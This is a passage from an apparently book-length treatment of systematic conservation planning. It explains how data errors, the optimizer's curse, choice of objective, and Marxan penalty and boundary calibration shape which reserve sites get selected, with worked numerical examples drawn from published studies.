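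Rodrigues and colleagues also conclude that older reserve networks may use extra land partly because the agencies that created them tried to protect each species at its best sites. Researchers had often found that existing networks used far more land than a minimum set would need, and had blamed haphazard planning. This explanation can't excuse reserves on land where a species barely survives, but it means that inefficiency alone is poor evidence of a bad plan.

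Optimization can favour places where a species barely survives. Suppose ten species live in the north of a region and ten in the south, and their ranges overlap in a narrow strip. A planner could protect all twenty by buying one site in the middle of the northern ranges and another in the middle of the southern ranges. A single site in the strip would also include all twenty, at half the cost, so the minimum-set solution is to buy that one. But every population there is at the edge of its species' range, where conditions are often barely suitable.

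In 2001 Miguel Araújo and Paul Williams described this pattern as "the bias of complementarity hotspots toward marginal populations". The same year, Gaston, Rodrigues and colleagues warned in *Complementary representation and zones of ecological transition* that minimum sets may be inadequate as a core reserve network if they tend to represent species at marginal sites.

Planners can see how much a list relies on marginal populations by counting species with and without them. *Are Endemic Bird Areas the best targets for conservation?* (1999) did this for areas that BirdLife had identified by their concentrations of narrow-ranging birds. The 22 African areas included 96.6% of the continent's resident land birds, but their core parts included only 85%. In South America the figures were 98.5% and 94.4%. Planners should know that the higher figures depend on marginal populations, although these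 may be the best placed to spread as the climate changes.

### How optimization picks out errors

Data errors do more damage in an optimized plan than in a random one, because the search favours sites that look better than they are. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that this happens even when the estimates are right on average.

Suppose a region has 100 sites, each truly worth 10 on some scale of conservation value. Surveyors estimate each value with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 3. If a planner buys the ten sites with the highest estimates, those estimates will average about 15, so the plan will appear to be worth about 150 when its true value is 100. The surveyors are unbiased, but by choosing the highest estimates, the planner selects the sites whose values were most overestimated.

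The general proof is short. Let V be a site's true value and E its estimate. Call the truly best site *b* and the site with the highest estimate *w*. Then V(w) can't exceed V(b), and E(w) can't be less than E(b), so

V(w) − E(w) ≤ V(b) − E(b).

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are right on average. The left-hand side, the true value of the chosen site minus its estimate, must therefore average zero or less. The curse is worse when there are more options. In the example, the highest of the 100 estimates would average about 17.5, compared with about 12.5 for the highest of three. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed, in a correction to the original simulations, that the curse is milder when the true values are far apart. A lucky error is then less likely to change which option is chosen.

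In this example the planner loses only credibility, since every site is equally good. But the planner may choose worse sites when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose surveyors estimate the value of half the sites with errors of standard deviation 1, and the other half with errors of standard deviation 5. Every site is again worth 10. The ten highest estimates will almost always come from the less reliable half, and will average about 17. If one of the more reliably estimated sites were actually worth 13, the planner would probably pass it over.

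Langford, Gordon and Bastin, in *When do conservation planning methods deliver?*, measured the effect on complete plans. They created a landscape of 1,600 habitat patches and 200 species, with rarity and richness modelled on plant surveys from Victoria, Australia. They then gave the planning methods faulty maps that showed each species in 30% more patches than it occupied. They recorded the budget at which each method seemed to have covered every species at least once, and the budget at which it really had. The table gives both as shares of the cost of buying the whole landscape.

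| Method | Apparent cost | True cost | True cost ÷ apparent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonation | 2.7% | 7.7% | 2.85 |
| Stepwise, most uncovered species first | 4.3% | 31.4% | 7.3 |
| Ranking by number of species | 32.8% | 34.1% | 1.04 |
| Random choice | About 67% | About 77% | About 1.15 |

The two methods that looked most efficient had the least reliable cost estimates. Both use complementarity to avoid covering a species twice, so a single false record can leave a species uncovered. A random plan can tolerate a few false records because it has covered most species many times over by the time it reaches the last one. The stepwise method seemed almost eight times cheaper than ranking by richness on the faulty maps, but it was only 8% cheaper on the true maps.

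Zonation remained the best method on the true maps, so poor data is no reason to go back to ranking by richness. But an agency that trusted the apparent requirement and budgeted 2.7% would have had about a third of what it needed. The standard is strict, since a plan that lacks one of the 200 species counts as unfinished. A planner content with 95% of the species would see a smaller gap.

Langford and colleagues then combined errors in the data with a test of survival. They used Marxan to select reserves on a real map of habitat east of Melbourne, and simulated the populations for 100 years while development destroyed everything outside the reserves. The next table gives the habitat target that kept each species' expected minimum population to at least 20% of what it would be with no habitat loss. The highest target they tried was 600 hectares.

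| Error in the planner's data | Striped legless lizard | Ringtail possum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 ha | 100 ha |
| Habitat supports half as many animals as the planner believes | 500 ha | 300 ha |
| Map overstates habitat by 50% | More than 600 ha | 600 ha |
| Both errors, and uncertain starting numbers | More than 600 ha | More than 600 ha |

Marxan met its target on the planner's map in every case, so its output would have looked equally successful whether the data were right or wrong. A target of 100 hectares was enough for the possum if the data were right, but far too low if they were wrong.

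### Correcting estimates and holding data back

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate before choosing, with Bayesian methods that move it towards what one would expect of a typical site. In the simplest version,

adjusted estimate = m + k(E − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here m is the average value of the sites, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in a site's estimate. Suppose m is 10 and τ is 4. A poorly surveyed site with an estimate of 15 and a σ of 5 drops to about 12.0. A well-surveyed site with an estimate of 13 and a σ of 1 drops only to about 12.8, so it now ranks first. If σ is the same for every site, the correction makes the estimated values more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged.

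The planner has to estimate τ. If the site estimates vary no more than survey error alone would make them, as in the region where every site is worth 10, τ is close to zero and every estimate shrinks to the average, which is correct for that region. If there are few sites or the survey error is poorly known, the planner has to set τ largely by judgement.

A planner can avoid that judgement by using one half of the survey data to choose sites and the other half to estimate their value. The chance errors that made a site look valuable in the first half don't carry over to the second. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared methods of this sort on simulated experiments, some of them modelled on tests that websites run to choose between designs. Splitting the data worked best when the options were similar, but when one option was far better than the rest, using its estimate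 without correction worked best. Conservation surveys are often too sparse to split, which limits planners' use of this method.

Planners can hold back species as well as surveys to test a plan. Langford and colleagues ran Marxan with the 25 rarest species in their invented landscape, on a small budget, and judged the plan by the 50 rarest. It covered only about half of the 50. Since it covered all 25 species it was given, it must have included almost none of the others. A planner who checked only the original 25 would have found them all covered. Real surrogates should do better than this, because real species share preferences for soil or climate and the invented ones don't.

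One result from the same experiment suggests that a broader objective can protect against bad data. With maps that overstated habitat by 50%, a plan for the 50 rarest species actually covered 56% of them, while a plan for the 75 rarest covered 66% of those same 50. The extra species may have kept the search from relying so heavily on false records of the first 50, but with only one comparison, the difference could also be luck.

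### Building doubt into the plan

Tulloch, Possingham and colleagues (2013), who worked on planning marine reserves from maps of coral reefs, call error one of the most pervasive forms of uncertainty in conservation data. A planner can allow for it by replacing each yes-or-no record with a probability. Let pᵢⱼ be the chance that species *i* really lives at site *j*. If the errors at different sites are independent, the chance that a plan misses the species altogether is the product of (1 − pᵢⱼ) over the selected sites. Requiring at least a 90% chance of including the species means keeping that product at or below 0.1. Taking logarithms turns the requirement into a sum:

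Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 2.3, where wᵢⱼ = −ln(1 − pᵢⱼ).

This has the same form as the target in the minimum-set problem, so an exact solver can handle it. One site with a recent record that is 90% certain would be enough. With old records that are each 50% certain, the plan would need four sites, because three would give only an 87.5% chance.

A target of one site per species is easily missed when maps contain false records. In Langford's first experiment, 30 of every 130 mapped patches for a species were false, or about 23%. If a plan included exactly one mapped patch for each of the 200 species, about 46 species would be missing from the protected sites. With two patches each, the number would fall to about 11, and with three, to about 2. The true numbers might be higher, because a false record makes a patch look more valuable and the search more likely to select it.

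To protect against extinction as well as false records, the planner can let pᵢⱼ be the chance that the species both lives at the site and survives there for the length of the plan. A large population then counts for much more than a few individuals at the edge of the range. Where nobody can estimate that chance, planners can set a minimum population and count only sites that exceed it. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that favouring the best sites does not require data as detailed as the bird census. Planners can also use rougher information, such as which sites seem to have the best habitat for a species. But several populations provide insurance only if they don't fail together. Three ponds in one valley may all dry out in the same drought, so a planner who wants three chances should choose ponds that are farther apart.

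*Robust optimization* requires a plan to meet its targets under several plausible versions of the data, which the planner lists without assigning probabilities. If one model places a rare frog in the east valley and another places it in the west, the planner buys both valleys or finds a third site where both models predict the frog. This costs more than a plan based on either model alone, and it protects only against the errors the planner thought to list.

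We know little about how well such methods work in practice. Langford, Gordon and colleagues point out in *Raising the bar for systematic conservation planning* that most tests, even of methods designed for uncertainty, use single case studies with real data. The errors in those data are unknown, so nobody can tell how far the plans fell short. The usual check is to change the inputs slightly and see whether the plan changes. This can identify a fragile plan, but it can miss one that is stable and wrong. If every map overstates a species' habitat, for example, small changes to the maps won't reveal the error.

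They recommend testing methods on many simulated landscapes, where researchers know the truth and can add errors of a known size. These tests are informative only to the extent that the added errors resemble real ones, but planners have hardly begun to measure how large the errors are in real maps of species and costs, or whether they cluster in particular places.

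## Choosing between targets, averages and minimums

Even with perfect maps, a planner must still decide how to divide protection among the features on them. When money is short, more protection for one species usually means less for another, and which species lose depends on how the objective combines them. In an invented region with three species, the same budget could buy either of two plans. The figures are the share of each species' range inside reserves.

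| | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Plan Y | 90% | 60% | 4% |

Plan Y protects far more in total but leaves species 3 almost unprotected. The two plans use the same maps and cost the same, so the choice between them depends on what the planner values.

### The shape of the benefit function

Most objectives convert the amount protected of each feature into a benefit, then combine the benefits. *Hitting the target and missing the point* (Carwardine, Klein and colleagues, 2009) compares five benefit functions for a single vegetation type with a target of 30%. The table gives the values of four of these functions at different levels of protection, using a square root as the example of diminishing returns.

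| Benefit function | 15% protected | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising to the target, then flat | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Diminishing returns | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1 |

The fifth is S-shaped and suits a species that gains little until a substantial amount of its habitat is safe, such as a forest animal in a fragmented landscape.

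The slope of the curve determines where an optimizer spends the next dollar. Targets are a simple way to spread effort, because the slope is zero once a feature meets its target and the money goes to another feature. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so the money goes wherever a percentage point of coverage is cheapest, even to a species that already has 90% while another has none. With diminishing returns, the slope falls as coverage rises, so the optimizer gradually shifts money to features with less protection.

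Carwardine and co-authors accept that the smooth curves match biology more closely, because protecting more of a feature usually helps it even after the plan has met a target. But nobody knows the right curve for most features. Planners often borrow its shape from the species–area relationship, in which larger areas contain more species but each extra hectare adds fewer. Targets are also easier to explain to a minister and, unlike a curve that never stops rising, they give planners a point at which the plan is finished.

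### Five rules applied to the two plans

| Rule | Plan X | Plan Y | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of species with at least 30% | 3 | 2 | X |
| Minimum coverage | 30% | 4% | X |
| Product of the three shares | 0.027 | 0.0216 | X |
| Average coverage | 30% | 51.3% | Y |
| Sum of the square roots | 1.64 | 1.92 | Y |

A planner who counts targets met gives no credit for coverage beyond the 30% target or for coverage that falls short of it. Coverage of 29% counts the same as zero, so if a species can't reach its target within the budget, the best plan under this rule gives it nothing. The result also depends heavily on the target chosen. With a target of 40%, plan X would meet no targets and plan Y would still meet two.

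Ranking plans by their minimum gives absolute priority to the species with the least protection. A plan that covered 5% of each species would rank above plan Y, which covers 4% of its least-protected species. Few planners would go that far, but the rule does prevent sacrificing one species for the rest.

The product compares plans by the proportional change in each species' coverage. Compared with X, plan Y triples the coverage of species 1, doubles that of species 2 and cuts that of species 3 to two-fifteenths, so its score is 3 × 2 × 2/15 = 0.8 times that of X. X therefore scores slightly higher. The two plans would tie if Y covered 5% of species 3 instead of 4%. A plan that left any species with no coverage would score zero, however well it covered the others.

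The average counts a percentage point the same for every species. Plan Y takes 26 points from species 3 and gives 90 to the other two, so its average is much higher.

The square root's diminishing returns help species with little protection, but not enough to save species 3. Raising a species from 4% to 5% adds about four and a half times as much to the score as raising one from 90% to 91%. The square root belongs to a family of rules that raise each species' figure to a power between 0 and 1, then add up the results. Hartig and Drechsler (2008) use this family in *The time horizon and its role in multiple species conservation planning* to adjust how much evenness counts. The lower the power, the more the rule favours an even plan. In this example, X overtakes Y only when the power falls below about 0.08. A species–area curve with a typical power of about a quarter would still favour Y, so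 a planner who adopts such a curve to protect the worst-off species should check whether it protects them.

### Adding or multiplying the chances of survival

Coverage is only a proxy, and the rules are easier to interpret if each figure is a species' chance of surviving to some date. The sum is then the expected number of surviving species. The product is the chance that every species survives, if their fates are independent.

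Nicholson and Possingham (2006), in *Objectives for Multiple-Species Conservation Planning*, compared several objectives, including the expected number of extinctions and the chance of at least one extinction. They found that the choice of objective can change how management options rank. Objectives based on joint probabilities, such as the chance of at least one extinction, can also mislead planners who don't know how the species' risks are correlated.

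Suppose one plan gives each of two frog species an 80% chance of survival, in ponds that would dry out in the same drought. Another gives each an 85% chance, in separate valleys. Under the first plan the species would survive or die out together, so the chance that both survive is 80%, not the 64% found by multiplying. Under the second it is 72%, so the first plan is better for a planner who wants no extinctions. But the first plan also has a 20% chance of losing both species, compared with about 2% for the second. The expected number of surviving species is 1.6 under the first plan and 1.7 under the second, whether or not the risks are linked, which is a practical reason to prefer sums.

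Multiplying survival probabilities is also risky when the budget can't save every species. A planner might have to choose between giving two species a 20% chance each and giving one 90% and the other 1%. The product is 0.04 for the even plan and 0.009 for the uneven one, so the even plan scores higher, although it would save 0.4 species on average instead of 0.91. Hartig and Drechsler warn that the plan with the highest product may even be the one with the fewest expected surviving species.

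Hartig and Drechsler also found that the sum of survival chances is sensitive to the time horizon. If a species has the same chance *x* of surviving each year, its chance of surviving *T* years is *x* to the power *T*, so small differences in *x* become large over time. Suppose an even plan gives two species a 98% chance each year, and an uneven plan gives them 99% and 96%. After 10 years the even plan has more expected survivors, 1.63 against 1.57. The order reverses after about 48 years, and after 100 years the uneven plan has more, 0.38 against 0.27. The product of the chances favours the even plan at every time horizon. Hartig and Drechsler don't regard this stability as a reason to multiply. They think society has to choose the time horizon, and that planners should show how much it affects the result.

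Planners who set a target for survival instead of area must decide how high a chance of survival to aim for. Di Fonzo, Possingham and colleagues studied this choice in *Evaluating Trade-Offs between Target Persistence Levels and Numbers of Species Conserved* (2015), using management plans for 682 threatened species in New Zealand. Each plan aimed for a 95% chance of survival over 50 years. The team lowered the target in steps, removed the least cost-effective sites from each plan, and calculated how many species would survive under budgets from NZ$0.5 million to NZ$40 million a year.

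A target of 95% was best only when the budget exceeded NZ$30 million. With less money, more species survived if managers accepted a lower chance of survival for each, but the best target never fell below 75%. The gain from choosing the best target was at most about 12 species out of an expected total of more than 400. These results used a benefit function in which the first few sites do most to keep a species alive. When Di Fonzo and co-authors assumed instead that every site helps equally, 95% was the best target at every budget.

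### What a guaranteed minimum costs

Cavalcante, Kujala and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating trade-offs between species targets and average coverage in spatial conservation planning*, measured how much average coverage planners give up when they insist on targets. They used five public datasets: European trees, Bornean butterflies, the world's land mammals, boreal birds and deep-water corals. For each dataset they tested three flat targets, of 10%, 20% and 30% of every species' range, and a sliding scale from 95% for the species with the smallest range to 20% for the one with the largest.

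The team first used prioritizr to find the smallest area that met all the targets. It then used Zonation, without targets, to rank the cells in the same landscape, and kept the highest-ranked cells until they filled the same total area. Each pair of figures below gives the average percentage of a species' range covered, with the ranking result first and the target result second.

| Dataset | Species | 10% target | 20% target | 30% target | Sliding target |
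|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European trees | 67 | 16 / 12 | 30 / 23 | 43 / 34 | 53 / 48 |
| Bornean butterflies | 77 | 14 / 11 | 27 / 22 | 38 / 33 | 90 / 86 |
| Boreal birds | 96 | 18 / 11 | 34 / 21 | 48 / 32 | 71 / 52 |
| Deep-water corals | 586 | 51 / 22 | 75 / 40 | 88 / 52 | 93 / 70 |
| Land mammals | 5,608 | 50 / 20 | 68 / 30 | 80 / 40 | 90 / 70 |

Ranking had the higher average in all twenty comparisons. With all the results pooled, it covered 71% of the average species' range, and the target-based plans covered 40%. Mammals make up 87% of the species, so these figures mostly describe mammals. If each dataset counts equally, the averages are about 54% and 36%. The gap was widest in the two global datasets and was only a few percentage points for the butterflies.

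Every species met its target in every target-based plan, whereas ranking guaranteed no minimum. For mammals at the 10% level, ranking covered an average of 50% of a species' range, but coverage varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Species with small ranges tended to get more coverage under ranking than under targets, so small ranges alone don't explain which species lost out. Cavalcante and co-authors explain that ranking achieves its higher average by giving up coverage of species that are hard or expensive to cover.

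Four of the six authors also wrote *Novel methods for spatial prioritization* (Moilanen, Lehtinen and colleagues, 2022), which presents the methods behind the current version of Zonation. Their interest in the software is a reason to treat the result with care, but they published the data and code, and the direction of the result follows from the design of the test. The target-based plan uses the smallest area that can meet every target. Unless several plans tie for smallest, any other plan of the same size must miss at least one target. The test therefore shows how much a minimum lowers the average when a planner has only as much land as the targets require. A planner with more land could meet every target and use the rest to raise the average, but the study did not test how much this would narrow the gap.

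A planner who moves from targets to ranking software still has to choose a rule for combining species, and that choice affects which species lose more of their range. Suppose one cell contains 10% of the remaining range of a single species, and another contains 3% of the remaining range of each of five species. If the program adds up the losses, the second cell is worth more, 15 against 10. If it counts only the largest loss in each cell, the first is worth more, 10 against 3. Moilanen and colleagues offer both rules and a compromise, the square root of the sum of squares, which gives 10 and about 6.7. Cavalcante and co-authors used the compromise. According to the *Zonation v.4.0 Manual* (Moilanen, Montesino Pouzols and colleagues, 2014), a rule that adds up benefits leaves a higher average across species but a lower minimum than one that counts only the largest loss.

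### The case against many small targets

The advantage in average coverage arises because each target removes some plans from consideration and adds none. The best average coverage among the remaining plans can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise. The same is true of any other overall measure of a plan. Laitila and Moilanen (2012), in *Use of many low-level conservation targets reduces high-level conservation performance*, showed that setting many targets for individual species and habitats can substantially reduce the return on conservation spending.

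Di Minin and Moilanen (2012), in *Empirical evidence for reduced protection levels across biodiversity features*, found the same effect in the Maputaland–Pondoland–Albany region of southern Africa, using targets that others had set for 253 features. On average, the target-based plan retained a significantly smaller share of each feature's distribution than the alternatives did. Di Minin and Moilanen attribute this to planners setting targets one feature at a time, without considering which species live together. Meeting some targets then required buying expensive land with relatively few species.

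The planner may have intended to accept lower average coverage. If a feature occurs only on expensive land with few other species, maximizing average coverage will tend to neglect it, and a planner can set a target to prevent this. Judging the plan by average coverage assumes that the average was the goal. The argument against targets is much stronger when nobody can justify them. A planner who sets a round-number target for each of 253 features, with no evidence that any of them needs that amount, lowers average coverage to secure minimums of unknown value.

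### Do targets invite destruction?

Some conservationists object to feature targets for different reasons. They argue that governments will take a target of 30% as permission to destroy the other 70%, and that most targets are too low to keep species alive. Carwardine and colleagues discuss these objections and four others: that targets override expert judgement, are unachievable, fail in intact landscapes, and can't handle complications such as climate change. They reply that most of the criticism comes from poor communication and misuse of targets. For example, they say planners should use expert knowledge with any method, and can treat an ambitious target as a long-term aim that shows how much more money is needed.

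They point out that a target is a minimum for protection and implies nothing about whether the remaining land may be destroyed. Clearing laws, fishing quotas and farming practices determine what happens there, just as they would if the planner had selected reserves by ranking. They think critics have partly confused targets with the threat categories Australian authorities assign to ecosystems. An ecosystem with less than 10% of its extent remaining counts as endangered, and one with less than 30% as "of concern". Critics say the system fails to protect ecosystems above 30%. Planners can instead use such categories to set higher targets for the most threatened features.

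They partly concede the charge that targets are too low, writing that the common policy targets of 10% to 30% of each major vegetation type "lack scientific validity". They defend a uniform share as fair to all ecosystems and as a way to stop governments from repeating the old mistake of leaving productive ones unprotected. Better targets would account for how rare a feature is, how the species breed and spread, and what threatens them, but those data are expensive and often missing. Tear, Kareiva and colleagues (2005), in *How Much Is Enough?*, likewise warned that without better science, planners would go on setting objectives through "intuition and best guesses".

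This defence also comes from people with an interest in the method, since Possingham, a co-author, helped develop Marxan. They are right that a target does not by itself permit anyone to clear land. The rezoning of the Great Barrier Reef left most of the park open to uses such as fishing and tourism, but those uses predated the target.

Part of the criticism still holds, because the objective stops rising once a target is met. Suppose a forest type still covers 80% of its original extent and has a target of 30%. Once the plan includes that 30%, the objective has the same value whether the other 50% is kept or cleared. This does no harm if planners use the result only to choose reserves. But if a government also uses it to decide where to allow mines or housing, the formula gives the unselected forest no value, even if officials read it correctly. A low target makes the damage worse because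 more of the forest is left without value. Fairness is a good reason to set a minimum for every ecosystem, but it doesn't show that 30% is enough for any of them.

### When to set a floor and when to use an average

A floor is appropriate when the planner wants to protect a particular feature however much other features gain, and can justify the floor's level. For example, biologists may have estimated how much habitat the last populations of an endangered frog need, or the law may require keeping a certain amount of a habitat. The Zonation manual similarly recommends targets when planners have a definite list of features to protect and a credible way to set a target for each.

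An average with diminishing returns is good enough when the features are mainly a sample of a larger set. If 200 mapped plants stand for thousands of unmapped plants and insects, losing coverage of one mapped plant matters less than how well the plan covers the whole group. An average also suits an agency that buys land as it comes up for sale, and a planner who could only guess at targets.

Most plans contain both kinds of feature, so planners can set floors for a few and maximize a sum over all of them. Let qᵢ be the share of feature *i* inside the plan, and lᵢ its floor. With costs and budget as before, the problem is to

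maximize Σᵢ √qᵢ

subject to qᵢ ≥ lᵢ for each feature that has a floor, and Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ ≤ B.

Suppose that in the invented region the same budget could also buy a plan Z, which covers 80%, 50% and 20% of the three species, and that species 3 needs at least 15%. The floor rules out Y. Of the two remaining plans, Z has the higher sum of square roots, 2.05 against 1.64. Its average coverage is just over one percentage point lower than Y's, but it covers five times as much of species 3. A planner who compared only the averages of Y and Z would choose Y. To find plans like Z, planners can raise the floor in steps and record how much the average falls each time.

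*Weighing conservation objectives* describes a related model, which combines the expected number of species in the reserves with the chance of including a chosen group of endangered ones. Planners could also combine objectives in a weighted sum, but Dujardin and Chadès (2016), in *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method*, caution that weighted sums favour extreme solutions and that the weights mean little to the people who set them. In their method, decision-makers name the level they would like for each objective, and a solver finds the closest plan it can. They then revise those levels after seeing the plan. Recent versions of prioritizr include this method and a hierarchical one, which optimizes the most important objective first and then improves the next without giving up more of the first than the planner allows.

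If the budget can't cover all the floors, an exact solver will report that no plan meets them, and the planner can look for more money or lower a particular floor and say why. Minimizing the largest shortfall from any target avoids this problem, but the solution may use only a small part of the budget. *Add minimum largest shortfall objective*, part of the documentation for prioritizr, warns that this can happen when one feature can't improve beyond a certain point, because helping the other features would not change the score. The planner should then fix that feature at the best level it can reach and run the optimization again for the rest.

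## Setting costs, penalties and constraints

When no plan can meet every target, an exact solver stops, but Marxan still returns a plan because it adds a penalty for each missed target to the cost of the land and looks for the lowest total. The planner sets the size of the penalty, which determines how readily the program misses a species' target to save money.

### Marxan's full objective

As before, xⱼ is 1 if the plan selects unit *j* and 0 if it does not, and cⱼ is the unit's cost. Serra-Sogas, Kockel and colleagues (2020), in *Marxan User Manual*, give a formula that amounts to

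score = Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + b Σⱼ Σₕ vⱼₕxⱼ(1 − xₕ) + Σᵢ fᵢpᵢsᵢ,

where the lowest score is best. The three terms are:

- the total cost of the selected units;
- the length of the plan's outer boundary, times a multiplier *b*. Here vⱼₕ is the length of the border between units *j* and *h*, which counts only if one of them is in the plan and the other is not;
- the penalties for missed targets. The shortfall sᵢ is the missing share of feature *i*'s target, from 0 if the plan meets the target to 1 if it has none of the feature. The base penalty pᵢ is the program's estimate of what it would cost to meet that target alone, and fᵢ is a penalty factor that the planner sets.

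Dollars, kilometres and missing species have no common unit, so *b* and fᵢ serve as exchange rates between them. The solver minimizes the score, so if missing a species adds 3 and the cheapest site where it lives adds 5, the solver leaves the species out.

Such a rate is easy to set too low by accident. Serra-Sogas and colleagues describe a feature with a target of 10 that occurs mainly in four units:

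| Unit | Cost | Amount of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |

Marxan estimates the base penalty by adding units in order of value for money until they reach the target. It takes units 1, 2 and 3, which cost 11, although units 2 and 3 alone would meet the target for 9. Ignoring boundaries, some of the possible plans score as follows:

| Plan | Cost | Shortfall | Score with a factor of 1 | Score with a factor of 2 |
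|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 11 | 22 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 6 | 20% | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| Units 2 and 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With a factor of 1, the best plan misses the target by a fifth. Any factor above about 1.4 makes units 2 and 3 the best choice. But if units 1 and 4 are already in the plan because other features need them, the plan has 9 of the 10 required. At a factor of 1, the remaining shortfall adds only 1.1 to the score, while the cheapest remaining unit costs 4. The factor would have to exceed 3.6 for Marxan to add that unit. Because the factor a feature needs depends on the rest of the plan, planners have to find it by trial.

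### Calibrating the penalty for missed targets

The *Marxan Good Practices Handbook* (Ardron, Possingham and Klein, 2010) reports a test on a problem with 99 planning units and 24 features. The testers gave every feature the same factor, ran the program repeatedly, and then tried another factor.

| Penalty factor | Plans that Marxan produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | Only five met every target |
| 10 | 90% met every target and cost less than 110% of the optimum |
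| 200 | Several in 100 missed a target |
| 20,000 | More missed a target than at 200, and almost half cost more than 110% of the optimum |

The huge penalty led to more missed targets because it interfered with Marxan's search. To swap an expensive site for a cheap one, Marxan's simulated annealing may have to drop the expensive site first and miss a target for a few steps. A very large penalty blocks those steps, so the search gets stuck. An exact solver doesn't search this way, so for its users the main danger is a penalty that is too low.

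The usual procedure starts with one factor for all features. If plans miss targets, the planner multiplies the factor by between two and ten and runs the program again. Once plans meet every target, the planner lowers the factor until plans miss some targets, then raises it slightly. A team in Washington State then adjusted each feature's factor separately. It started every factor at 2, added 1 for any feature that missed its target, and repeated this until every feature met its target in at least 38 runs in a row. At least 97% of the factors stayed at 2, and none rose above 6. Factors that rise are worth a closer look because their features may occur only on expensive land. If a target exceeds the total amount of the feature in the region, no penalty can make a plan meet it, and the planner has to change the target.

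### Calibrating the boundary multiplier

A compact reserve is usually easier to manage and has less edge exposed to farms and roads. Marxan gives compactness no weight when *b* is zero, so it may select scattered fragments. Setting *b* too high makes it add large blocks of land that aren't needed to meet any feature's target, because they shorten the boundary.

The right multiplier for boundary length depends on the units of measurement. In one of Ardron and colleagues' examples, planning units cost between 10 and 50 and have boundaries 30,000 to 60,000 metres long. A multiplier of 1 would make cost almost irrelevant, while 0.001 would bring the cost and boundary terms to a similar size. That is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't show what a shorter boundary is worth.

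A more systematic method starts by calculating *b* from the two extreme plans. Suppose the cheapest plan costs 100 and has a boundary of 900 km, and the most compact plan costs 400 and has a boundary of 300 km. The compact plan costs 300 more and has 600 km less boundary, a difference of 0.5 per kilometre. With *b* at 0.5, both plans score 550. A plan that cost 150 and had a boundary of 500 km would score 400, so the search would prefer it to either extreme. The planner can repeat the calculation with this plan and either extreme to find further compromises.

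Ardron and colleagues describe a real case in which the method gave a multiplier of about 0.0009. Values of 0.1, 1 and 10 all produced similar plans that were already as clustered as possible. A planner who tried only those three values might have concluded that the multiplier hardly mattered.

prioritizr's *Calibrating trade-offs tutorial* also has planners generate several plans and compare cost with boundary length. They typically look for the point where further compactness becomes much more expensive. Finding it still leaves them to judge whether the extra compactness is worth the price. They also need to check the targets again after every change to *b*. An isolated site adds a lot of boundary, so a higher multiplier can make it cheaper for Marxan to miss the target of a species that lives only there.

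### When to use a hard constraint

No gain elsewhere can make up for breaking a hard constraint, because the solver rejects any plan that breaks one. Targets in the minimum-set problem are hard constraints, and prioritizr's *Package overview* treats such constraints as separate from the objective.

A constraint is better than a penalty when no saving would justify breaking the rule, as when protecting a species' last population or meeting a legal duty. It also suits a budget that an agency can't exceed. Marxan can only discourage overspending with another penalty, and if that penalty is low, a plan may go slightly over budget. A penalty makes more sense for compactness, since a slightly longer boundary is only slightly worse.

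Planners can lock in a site that must be in the plan, which fixes its xⱼ at 1, and lock out a town or a mine. They could instead imitate a constraint with an enormous penalty, but the test above shows how that can make the search work poorly. Ardron and colleagues advise against using Marxan to choose which targets to miss, because the resulting trade-offs are generally invalid and hard to follow. They recommend openly lowering a target instead.

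Constraints can raise the cost of a plan without anyone noticing, because the formula has no separate term for the increase. For instance, planners often lock in existing reserves, and Marxan then tends to add new ones around them to reduce boundary length. Ardron and colleagues suggest running the program with and without the locks. The difference in cost is the amount added by keeping the old reserves as the core of the network. Planners may still want to keep them, since governments rarely trade away a park, but they should know how much this adds.

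### What "cost" can mean

Serra-Sogas and colleagues list several meanings of cost, including area, purchase price, lost income and management. In an invented example, a plan needs one of three sites, each of which would meet its targets equally well:

| Site | Area | Purchase price | Income lost each year | Running cost each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh near a town | 2 km² | $9 million | $0.5 million | $0.3 million |
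| Grazing land | 5 km² | $4 million | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Remote forest | 12 km² | $3 million | $0.1 million | $0.4 million |

A planner would buy the marsh to minimize area, the forest to minimize the purchase price or lost income, and the grazing land to minimize running costs. The purchase price and 30 years of running costs, ignoring interest, total $18 million for the marsh, $15 million for the forest and $7 million for the grazing land. An agency that looked only at the purchase price would buy the forest, which costs $1 million less than the grazing land now but $9 million more to run over the 30 years.

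Marxan accepts only one cost per unit, so planners sometimes add several together. They can reasonably add purchase price to running costs, because an agency pays both in dollars. But adding lost income to purchase price counts much of the same loss twice, since the price of land reflects the income buyers expect from it. Gustafson and Steiner (2025) estimate that protected land in the United States is worth 45% less on average, mainly because owners can no longer develop it. That loss is real even if the agency never buys the land.

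Combining costs in different units, such as dollars and days of fishing, requires another exchange rate. Serra-Sogas and colleagues recommend running the program separately with each cost and comparing the plans. This also helps show who would bear the costs, which a single total hides.

### Land prices and the threat of development

In a 1998 paper, Amy Ando, Jeffrey Camm, Stephen Polasky and Andrew Solow used county data on land prices and endangered species in the United States to test what a conservation plan gains by accounting for prices. A planner who covers the species in as few counties as possible treats a county of expensive suburbs the same as a county of cheap rangeland. Plans that accounted for prices could cover the same number of species for substantially less money, or more species with the same budget.

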